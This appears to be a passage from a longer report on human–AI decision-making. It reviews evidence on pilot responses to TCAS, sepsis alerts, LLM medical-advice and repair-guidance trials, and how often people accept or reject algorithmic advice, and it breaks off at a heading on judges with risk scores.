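Aircraft designers have dealt with the problem by including the pilot's delay in the calculation. Large passenger and cargo aircraft around the world carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off if there is a risk of collision. These instructions, called resolution advisories, usually come about 20 to 40 seconds before the potential collision, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

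TCAS projects an upward and a downward manoeuvre and picks the one that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), each projection assumes that the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates steadily. An adviser that assumed an instant response could warn too late or choose a direction that no longer works five seconds later. In earlier simulations, TCAS with this allowance for delay reduced collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both pilots responded.

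The instructions are also few and coarse. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible advisories for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Each is an instruction to keep a vertical speed or move towards a new one. The system stays silent unless it detects a potential collision, to avoid distracting the pilot. Adding instructions about turning or changing speed could in principle avoid more collisions, but *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) notes that a pilot who receives several instructions at once may be less likely to respond to any particular one.

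Many pilots do not respond to TCAS advisories in the way the system's design assumes. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds and could judge the response to 1,032 of them. After 8 seconds, 38% of the aircraft had the required vertical speed, and 34% were moving in the direction opposite to the instruction. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55% of aircraft had the required speed after 12 seconds.

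But an 8-second test is too strict. A pilot in level flight who takes the allowed five seconds to react and then accelerates normally needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the standard descent rate, and so just fails. An aircraft still climbing at 8 seconds counts as moving the wrong way, even if the pilot has started to level off. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore made a second assessment of a somewhat smaller set of advisories, allowing for reaction time and acceleration. By this measure, 55% of pilots were following the advisory after 8 seconds and 54% after 12, and only 1% had manoeuvred in the wrong direction.

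So slow responses explain many of the apparent failures, but almost half of the advisories still did not get a full response. Waiting longer made little difference for advisories to climb. Of 35 pilots who had not reacted after 8 seconds, 13 no longer needed to because the advisory had ended. Of the other 22, 20 had still not reacted after 12 seconds and 2 had moved the wrong way. These pilots had either not noticed the advisory or decided against it, and allowing for slow reactions does not solve either problem.

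Some pilots who did not follow an advisory may have been right. Londner and Moss (2017) explain in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that US crews may disregard an advisory when they can see the other aircraft and keep safely clear of it. In one US dataset they cite, 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. In the European data, pilots who followed an advisory to descend passed the other aircraft at an average vertical distance of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for those who did not respond, but this comparison includes only 14 close encounters.

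Londner and Moss also question the use of one standard pilot model in safety simulations. They analysed about 81,000 US encounters and found that pilots' likelihood of responding depended on circumstances such as whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current direction. When they included this variation in simulations of dangerous encounters, the results suggested that standard models may underestimate the risk of collision. A designer who allows five seconds for the average pilot can therefore still misjudge the encounters in which pilots are least likely to respond.

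Letting the aircraft carry out the advisory removes most of the delay, and Airbus offers a function that does this by linking its autopilot and flight guidance to TCAS. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of test runs and that automatic execution raised this share. But automatic execution greatly reduced the proportion of time in compliance during "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

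### Sepsis alerts

In hospitals, the delay can last hours. TREWS is a program that monitors patient records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Over two years at five hospitals, it produced 31,591 alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

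After feedback from clinicians, the designers had also made the version at one hospital wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. Waiting can make an alert more convincing, but it leaves less time for treatment to help.

The main outcome study of TREWS, published in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, which reviews the result, notes that the study did not randomize clinicians' response times.

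The factors that lead to quick confirmation can also affect survival independently. A well-staffed ward may answer alerts faster and also give better care in other ways. A patient with typical symptoms is easier to confirm and may also be easier to treat. The bias could also run the other way if clinicians hurry most for the patients who are closest to death. Adjustment can account only for differences that the hospital recorded, so the 3.3 points may overstate or understate what faster confirmation would achieve.

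That comparison also cannot show what the alerts contribute, because every patient in it had one. A trial in Thailand provides better evidence because it randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without a sepsis alert. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of the patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. At three hours, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that an alert can modestly speed up treatment.

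### Agents that wait for approval

A person can also delay a task that an AI agent carries out itself, if the agent has to ask permission first. The agent may need only seconds to act once it has an answer, so nearly all of the delay comes from the person noticing the request and deciding. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes an approval step that can stay open for months without keeping the agent running. The software allows waits that long, but actual waits depend on the people who answer.

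If the right action changes once a day on average, then under the decay model, an action approved an hour after the agent proposes it has a 96% chance of still being right. If the request sits unread for 60 hours over a weekend, the chance is 8%. The agent can guard against this by checking the situation again just before it acts, and asking again if something relevant has changed. The person can also approve a rule with limits, such as refunds of up to $50 on orders that have not shipped, which stays right longer than approval of a single refund.

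How often an agent should stop to ask also depends on how quickly the approver answers. Suppose an agent works for an hour and a person checks the result at the end. An extra check after 30 minutes would save half an hour of wasted work if the agent has already made a mistake that the person can spot. If the person answers within 5 minutes, the check saves time on average when more than one task in six contains such a mistake. If the person takes two hours, the check adds more time than it can save, even if every task contains a mistake. It may still be worth having if the mistake would do harm before the end of the hour.

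## Misunderstanding between the person and the model

Advice that arrives in time can still fail if either the person or the model misunderstands the other. Someone whose phone has no mobile data may not mention that they crossed a border that morning, so the model doesn't suggest roaming as the cause. Or the model may list four possible causes, including the right one, but the person gives up after trying two of the others. An agent with access to the phone avoids both problems.

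The two failures have different remedies. A model with too little information has to ask for more, however much it knows about phones. An owner given four possible causes needs a shorter list or help choosing among them.

### A trial with ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which both failures occurred. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they were ill at home. Participants had to choose the care they needed on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice.

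Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the right kind of care. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list, even if it also named wrong ones.

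Three groups each consulted a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers, with at most two from any one person. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
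|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure, and they did significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which at these rates is a lead of about 13 percentage points. Uplift was therefore negative, and the share of the gap recovered was about −0.3. The control group also had 1.57 times the odds of naming one of the more serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out.

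The four groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right kind of care. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% expected from random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The models' own scores on this question ranged over 16 points, from Llama 3 at the lowest to GPT-4o at the highest, but their users' scores did not clearly differ. GPT-4o's users scored at least 20 points lower than the model alone. The difference between Llama 3 and its users was small enough to be due to chance.

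The participants may not have noticed how little the models had helped. Participants who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to family and friends for medical purposes.

### Where the loss occurred

Bean and colleagues searched all the conversations for conditions on the doctors' lists. At least one came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or 69% on average. When the models had the full scenario, they named one in 95% of cases. The rate was therefore about 26 points lower in the conversations, and it fell by at least another 34 points in the participants' final answers.

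Incomplete descriptions explain part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In one gallstones case, the participant never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to the diagnosis.

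A small omission could reverse the advice. Two people sent GPT-4o very similar messages about the headache scenario, describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden onset is typical of bleeding around the brain. But the other symptoms can also indicate meningitis, which was on the doctors' list, so the second answer was dangerous even given the description GPT-4o had.

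The models made other mistakes that a fuller description might not have prevented. In two of the 30 conversations, the model based its answer on one incidental term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. One reply recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line.

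Part of the first loss may come from what participants asked rather than from misunderstanding. A participant who asked only whether to see a doctor gave the model less reason to list possible conditions than the direct question did. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which also limited what the model was likely to mention.

The second loss was larger. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants then wrote down 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on it. Someone picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so participants were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

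This failure is especially striking because the scoring rule did not penalize wrong guesses. A participant with no medical knowledge could have copied down every condition in the conversation and been correct about 69% of the time, far more often than the control group. However, this would not have made the participant any better at judging their illness, and a real patient with a long list of possible conditions still has to decide what to do.

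Participants judged the AI's advice in different ways. One explained their choice by saying that the AI seemed quite confident. Another deliberately withheld information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. A few corrected the model. In a kidney stone scenario, for example, Llama 3 first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant steered it to the right answer.

### Limits of the comparison

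The participants were acting out written scenarios and knew only what was on the page. A real patient can press on the sore spot and answer questions that no scenario writer thought of, but may also be frightened or in pain, and has no page that sets out the medical history. Real patients might therefore get either more or less from the same models.

The standalone test was also unusually favourable to the models, because they received complete descriptions that doctors had written to be clear. Patients rarely give a doctor anything like that. The models scored 94.9% after somebody else had gathered and written down the facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. The participants had the same text, however, and could have passed all of it on.

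The scores for naming conditions may exaggerate the gap too. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that gives a longer list has more chances of a match. The question about care avoids this problem because it allows only one answer. On that question, the models' average lead over the people using them was about 13 points, compared with more than 60 for naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far stronger. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical tests but did not know whether people using them would benefit. They also repeated the trial with simulated users, whose scores were higher than the human participants' scores and only weakly predicted them.

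### Advice before questions

Doctors do not rely on patients to know which facts are important. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested whether current models ask for this information before they give advice. They wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague, harmless-sounding message, then reveals more serious facts in later messages. In one, the patient first writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and later reveals that they have diabetes, have skipped an insulin dose and are breathing strangely. Together, these facts suggest ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

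They ran each case once with each of three models, chosen to resemble the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered any question. For the sore leg, which could have been caused by a blood clot, all three models recommended treatments for a strained muscle. The exception was the chest-pain case, where all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions, presumably because chest pain sounds alarming from the start.

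Most of these first replies also contained questions, but usually alongside the advice. The order matters if some people stop reading early. Suppose that 1,000 people send the message about food poisoning and 20 have an illness that makes home care dangerous. If the questions come at the end of a long reply and 30% of readers never reach them, about 6 of the 20 will see the advice to sip water and eat toast but not the questions. A reply containing only the questions would not give false reassurance to people who stop reading early.

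Hua and colleagues then added a general instruction to ask first, correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care and write a summary for a clinician. With this instruction, the models did not give self-care advice before the patient's first answer in any of the 12 cases. But they did not always ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, no model had originally asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, and only one of the three did with the instruction.

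The models often corrected a bad start in later messages. Even without the instruction, they corrected 8 of the 9 unsafe plans the patient stated, such as going to sleep despite the symptoms. But the cases revealed their serious facts at set points, and a real patient may never mention them. Hua and colleagues also ran two of the cases with a simulated patient who answered only what the model asked. The results show that 2026 models can start badly, but there were too few cases, and no human patients, to show how often they do so in ordinary use.

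A description of an illness can also mislead a model, even when it leaves nothing out. Hua and colleagues summarise a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which family or friends played down the symptoms in some written scenarios. In borderline cases, this made the odds of a changed recommendation about 12 times higher (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. Pulse Today, a news site for British GPs, reports that the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use the service.

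### Trials with real patients

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does better when it leads the conversation with people who are actually ill. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chat system based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots mostly do. The other four kept asking questions, which were either taken from a doctor's standard list or chosen by the model.

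At the end, the system listed possible causes. The list counted as correct if its top five included the diagnosis the user later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four versions that led the interview were 27.57% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. Their accuracy was about 75%, so the user-led version was right in about 59% of cases if the 27.57% is a relative difference, or about 47% if it is a difference in percentage points. Each of the four did significantly better than the user-led version.

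Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard medical questions and 72.1% when the model chose its own, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that much of the information missing from user-led conversations can easily be obtained by asking a fixed list of questions.

Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the system, although they might have done better if they could have asked their own questions. The system's advantage was larger when the clinicians were unsure of their diagnosis. So a conversation that left a doctor unsure could still contain enough information for the model to make an accurate diagnosis.

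Only 1,228 of the experiment's 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis, and some of those reports may have been wrong. A more important gap is that Breda and colleagues scored the system's list of possible causes, not what the participants understood or did. A better interview reduces the first loss in Bean and colleagues' trial, but a user who receives five possible causes still has to make sense of them.

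*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate interviewer, AMIE, at a clinic in Boston. AMIE uses Gemini 2.5 and keeps a running summary of the patient, along with lists of possible diagnoses and facts still missing. Before it offers an assessment, it repeats its understanding to the patient and asks for corrections, which can catch a misunderstanding that neither side has noticed.

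One hundred patients talked with AMIE up to five days before their appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three did in 75%. Blinded reviewers rated its diagnoses about as good as those of the patients' doctors, but preferred the doctors' treatment plans for practicality and cost. Patients were largely satisfied with the conversations.

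The 90% is encouraging, but it is not comparable with the results in Bean and colleagues' trial. The clinic had excluded emergencies, and every patient had a single main complaint, spoke English and used a computer instead of a phone. A doctor watched each conversation and afterwards cleared up any mistakes with the patient. The doctor at the appointment could read AMIE's list beforehand, so the final diagnosis was not fully independent of it. The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so the results do not show whether AMIE improved anyone's decisions.

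### Guiding a customer through a repair

Medical advice usually ends with a decision about what care to seek. In technical support, the person also has to carry out steps and report what happened, so new misunderstandings can arise at every step. The telecom tasks in τ²-bench test this with a simulated customer. Barres and colleagues built them from 15 groups of small faults, such as airplane mode being on, and combined two to nine faults in each task. They selected 114 tasks in which the customer has no service, has no mobile data or cannot send picture messages.

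GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the tasks when it guided the customer, and o4-mini completed 42%. When the models controlled everything themselves, including the phone, they completed about 52% and 67%, gains of 18 and 25 points. The stronger model, o4-mini, lost more points by guiding, but both lost a similar share, a little over a third of the tasks they could complete alone.

Both models guided the customer more successfully when they had the list of correct steps from the start, and the benefit was larger for o4-mini. So some failures in the ordinary mode still came from working out the repair.

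Misunderstood instructions account for only part of the 18- and 25-point differences between acting and guiding. A model working alone has the problem set out in its ticket, but one guiding a customer has to learn about it through conversation. This is a realistic part of an adviser's job, but it means the differences reflect the difficulty of learning about the problem as well as the difficulty of explaining the solution.

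The simulated customer also made mistakes. Human reviewers found them in 8 of the 50 telecom conversations they checked, and in 3 of those the mistake made the repair impossible. The customer's error rates were much higher in Barres and colleagues' two other sets of tasks, at 40% and 47%. The telecom customer was more reliable because its phone controls limited what it could do.

On shorter repairs, the models' success rate was roughly 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they acted alone than when they guided a customer. The difference fell below 20 points on longer repairs because the models also failed more often when they acted alone. When they guided a customer through repairs of more than seven steps, their success rate was close to zero.

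Barres and colleagues gave some of the simulated customers a personality. The "easy" customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with everyday phone functions, listens patiently and reports the result of each instruction in detail. The "hard" customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming, gets confused by step-by-step instructions and shares information only when asked. Models generally completed more tasks with the easy customer.

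Surprisingly, customers with no description were about as difficult as the hard one, or more so. One possible reason is that the easy customer's description includes an instruction to give detailed feedback, which a customer without a description may not do. Another is that some types received harder tasks by chance. Barres and colleagues assigned each task one of the three customer types at random, so each type was tested on different faults, and with about 38 tasks per type, such an imbalance could easily have occurred.

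### Scores near 100%

These results are from models of early 2025, and newer ones have almost eliminated the failures. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had completed 99.25% of the telecom tasks, averaged over five trials. Giving the model full control of the phone, instead of having it guide the simulated customer, could therefore raise its score by less than one percentage point.

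Some developers had adjusted the prompts for their tests, which makes scores harder to compare. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports scores of 98.0% for GPT-5.5 and 92.8% for GPT-5.4, with the original prompts and GPT-4.1 still playing the customer. Barres and colleagues had also used GPT-4.1 as the customer, so a better customer cannot explain why the newer models completed almost every repair. Serious errors by the customer can have ruined at most 2% of GPT-5.5's attempts, compared with 6% in the conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed. Clearer guidance may have prevented some of these errors.

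This is good evidence that the large drop in performance when models guided people in 2025 was not inherent in the task. A model can learn to ask for the right readings, give instructions in a workable order and check the result. But the test no longer distinguishes a good adviser from an excellent one. In Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, an independent comparison, even small, fast models such as GLM-4.7-Flash are among the top scorers, at about 99%. Barres and colleagues also published their code and tasks, so developers can train models on very similar problems, and some of the improvement may be specific to this test.

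We can also learn little from a score of 99% about misunderstandings that the simulated customer cannot have. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not explicitly model the gap in knowledge between an expert and a novice, which an adviser has to adapt its explanations to bridge. The customer operates the phone by calling named functions, so it can't tap the wrong icon or get lost in a menu. The retired librarian may become anxious and interrupt with questions, but when this customer checks the status bar, the software returns exactly what the bar shows.

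## Which advice people accept and which they reject

People can receive advice in time, understand it and still decide against it. Rejecting advice helps only when the advice is wrong, so the result depends on which recommendations people follow as well as how many. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, participants were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions out of a conversation. Experienced professionals also have trouble telling good advice from bad.

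### How selective a person has to be

In the invented example used earlier, the model is right in 90% of cases and the person alone in 60%. Suppose that hard cases tend to be hard for both, so that the person alone is right in 62% of the cases where the model is right and in 42% of the cases where it is wrong. The person's overall accuracy is still 60% (0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 42%).

Let a be the share of correct recommendations that the person accepts, and b the share of wrong ones. When they reject a recommendation, they use their own judgement. There are four possibilities:

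- The model is right and the person accepts. The result is right, which adds 0.9 × a.
- The model is right and the person rejects. They are still right 62% of the time, which adds 0.9 × (1 − a) × 0.62.
- The model is wrong and the person accepts. The result is wrong and adds nothing.
- The model is wrong and the person rejects. They are right 42% of the time, which adds 0.1 × (1 − b) × 0.42.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

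advised performance = 0.60 + 0.342a − 0.042b

A person who accepts 70% of all advice, right or wrong, reaches 0.60 + 0.239 − 0.029 = 81%. To beat the model's 90% while accepting 20% of the wrong advice, they must accept more than 90.2% of the correct advice, because 0.342a must be greater than 0.30 + 0.0084, where a is the share of correct advice they accept.

| Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Advised performance |
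|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 81.0% |
| 70% | 20% | 83.1% |
| 70% | 0% | 83.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 87.0% |
| 95% | 20% | 91.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 94.2% |

Even a person who rejects every wrong recommendation does worse than the model if they also reject more than about 12% of the correct ones, because only 10% of all recommendations are wrong. Rejecting a wrong recommendation prevents a bad result 42% of the time, and rejecting a correct one causes a bad result 38% of the time. Rejections therefore improve results overall only if more than 47.5% of the rejected recommendations are wrong.

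Adherence alone does not measure how well a person chooses which advice to accept. Two people can both have an adherence of 83% and differ in how often they are right. One who accepts 90% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice gets almost 90% of cases right, while one who accepts 81% of correct advice and all wrong advice gets about 83.5% right.

Choosing which advice to accept matters more when the model is less reliable. If the model is right only 60% of the time and the person's 62% and 42% stay the same, accepting all the correct advice adds 23 percentage points and accepting all the wrong advice subtracts 17.

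Like the earlier calculation, the formula assumes that acceptance does not otherwise depend on whether the person would have been right without the advice. People will do better than the formula predicts if they reject advice mainly when they have good grounds for their own answer, and worse if they are most stubborn when they are mistaken.

### Attitudes to advice and to algorithms

People sometimes reject good advice because they give their own opinion too much weight. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologists Yaniv and Kleinberger had people make an estimate, showed them an adviser's estimate and let them revise their own. People gave the advice less weight than their first opinion. The researchers' explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but not for the adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

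People may also object to algorithms in particular. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet credit Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) with first documenting "algorithm aversion", a general preference for relying on humans. In those experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they had some control over its output, which suggests that they object partly to giving up control.

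Logg and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary people followed the same numerical advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. The preference weakened when the alternative was people's own estimate, and experts in particular tended to stay with their own judgement.

The findings on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are compatible. People in the aversion experiments had seen the algorithm make mistakes, while those in the appreciation experiments mostly knew only that the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. A person can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own opinion to both.

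Doctors may now care little whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from a human specialist. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed had written them. This is evidence against a strong aversion to AI among these doctors, but it does not show whether they judged the advice well, since a doctor who accepted all advice would also adopt it at the same rate from either source.

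The way advice is written can affect whether people trust it, even when they don't know who wrote it. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study in which 300 people judged medical answers without knowing their source. They rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy and valid than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. The readers evidently responded to something in the writing that did not help them notice errors. A preference for algorithms cannot explain their ratings, because they did not know which answers came from the AI.

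### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

An expert who takes a model's opinion seriously can still combine it badly with their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw a model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

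The model, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the model's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the model lacked.

The average includes both gains and losses. The predictions helped when the model predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the model's confidence was low, or when the radiologist had already been confident that there was no abnormality.

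Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for how people revise a probability. It works with odds, so a 20% chance becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In the version that fits the radiologists best,

odds after advice = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the model's evidence)^0.26

The strength of the evidence is how much more likely the model's prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. Someone who perfectly combined two independent pieces of evidence would use an exponent of 1 for both. The radiologists' exponent of 0.26 for the model's evidence means that they gave it far too little weight.

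For example, suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the model's prediction is ten times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the two opinions rest on separate evidence, the correct odds are 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, or a probability of 71%. According to the formula, the typical radiologist raises the estimate only to 35%.

But the radiologist and the model have looked at the same X-ray, so their opinions do not rest on separate evidence. If the radiologist's 20% already takes account of everything the model found, the correct probability is still 20%, and 35% is too high. The best-fitting formula leaves out this overlap, and the radiologists apparently ignored it too. They could therefore react too little to the model in one case and too much in another.

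Giving the model too little weight cannot explain the harm by itself. A radiologist who makes only that mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision they change improves. Counting the evidence they share with the model twice can push them past the right answer or in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues identified the quarter of readings in which the advice should help even a radiologist who double-counts. In those readings, the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict fell by 9.5 percentage points. In the other three-quarters it rose by 3 to 4 points, which roughly cancelled the gain.

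Unless training can correct these mistakes, showing radiologists every prediction is a poor use of the model. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the model alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. For one of the two abnormalities they studied, if missing a diagnosis is very harmful, a radiologist should be involved in about half of the cases, usually without seeing the prediction. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own evidence perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

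Participants had received an explanation of the model and seen 50 example cases, and few thought it inaccurate. They had not spent months working with it and learning where it tends to fail, which might have improved their use of it.

### Doctors who follow wrong labels

People should be able to learn from experience when a model is wrong, at least if they can see the results of their decisions. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and after each decision saw whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive.

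The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

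| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Hardly sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

When the drug was effective, the wrong labels kept about 17 in every 100 patients labelled "hardly sensitive" from recovering. The physicians' treatment rate for these patients was 34 percentage points lower, and treatment raised the chance of recovery by 50 points.

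The physicians had good reason to follow the labels at first, since they had no other information about the patients. Sixty patients are also too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 others. With so few patients, the two recovery rates could easily differ by 14 points by chance alone, so a physician who began by trusting the AI could sensibly have kept some of that trust.

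Chance is a much weaker explanation for why physicians rated a useless drug at 68. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. Many physicians may have rated the drug by how often treated patients got better, without subtracting how often untreated ones did. Physicians who followed the label had few untreated "highly sensitive" patients, which made that comparison harder.

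Vinas and colleagues measured how reliable physicians thought the AI was, and their general attitudes to AI, only in the first experiment. Neither was significantly related to how much the physicians followed the labels. To find out whether staff rely too much on a model, an organisation therefore can't depend on asking them how much they trust it.

Because the disease was invented, the physicians also could not use their medical knowledge, which is their main defence against bad advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which physicians could use it. Wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Expertise seems to protect people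 when it gives them an independent way to check the answer. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, people could check the advice only by keeping track of the results.

### Merchants and salespeople

In a field experiment at a car parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) let merchants override the recommendations of a data-driven tool. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77%.

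The merchants' overrides raised profits for products in the growth stage of their life cycle but lowered them for mature and declining products. A new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, and a merchant may have heard from customers or suppliers that demand is about to rise. An old product has years of data, so the merchant probably has little to add.

The retailer could also collect its buyers' knowledge before the algorithm runs. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests letting the buyers choose which products to stock and letting the algorithm distribute them among the stores. The buyers then contribute what they know about a product's prospects without judging thousands of separate recommendations. The article cautions that the details may vary by industry and over time.

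People can also gain from advice that contains no new information. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a field experiment at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. The researchers built a model of each salesperson from that person's own past pricing. When salespeople saw their model's price and could adjust their quote, profits on those quotes were 11% higher than in the control group. The model had less information about the customer than the salesperson did, but it would have set the more profitable price in most cases. It applied the salesperson's usual policy consistently, whereas some of what looks like expert discretion is variation from one day to the next.

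### Judges with risk scores

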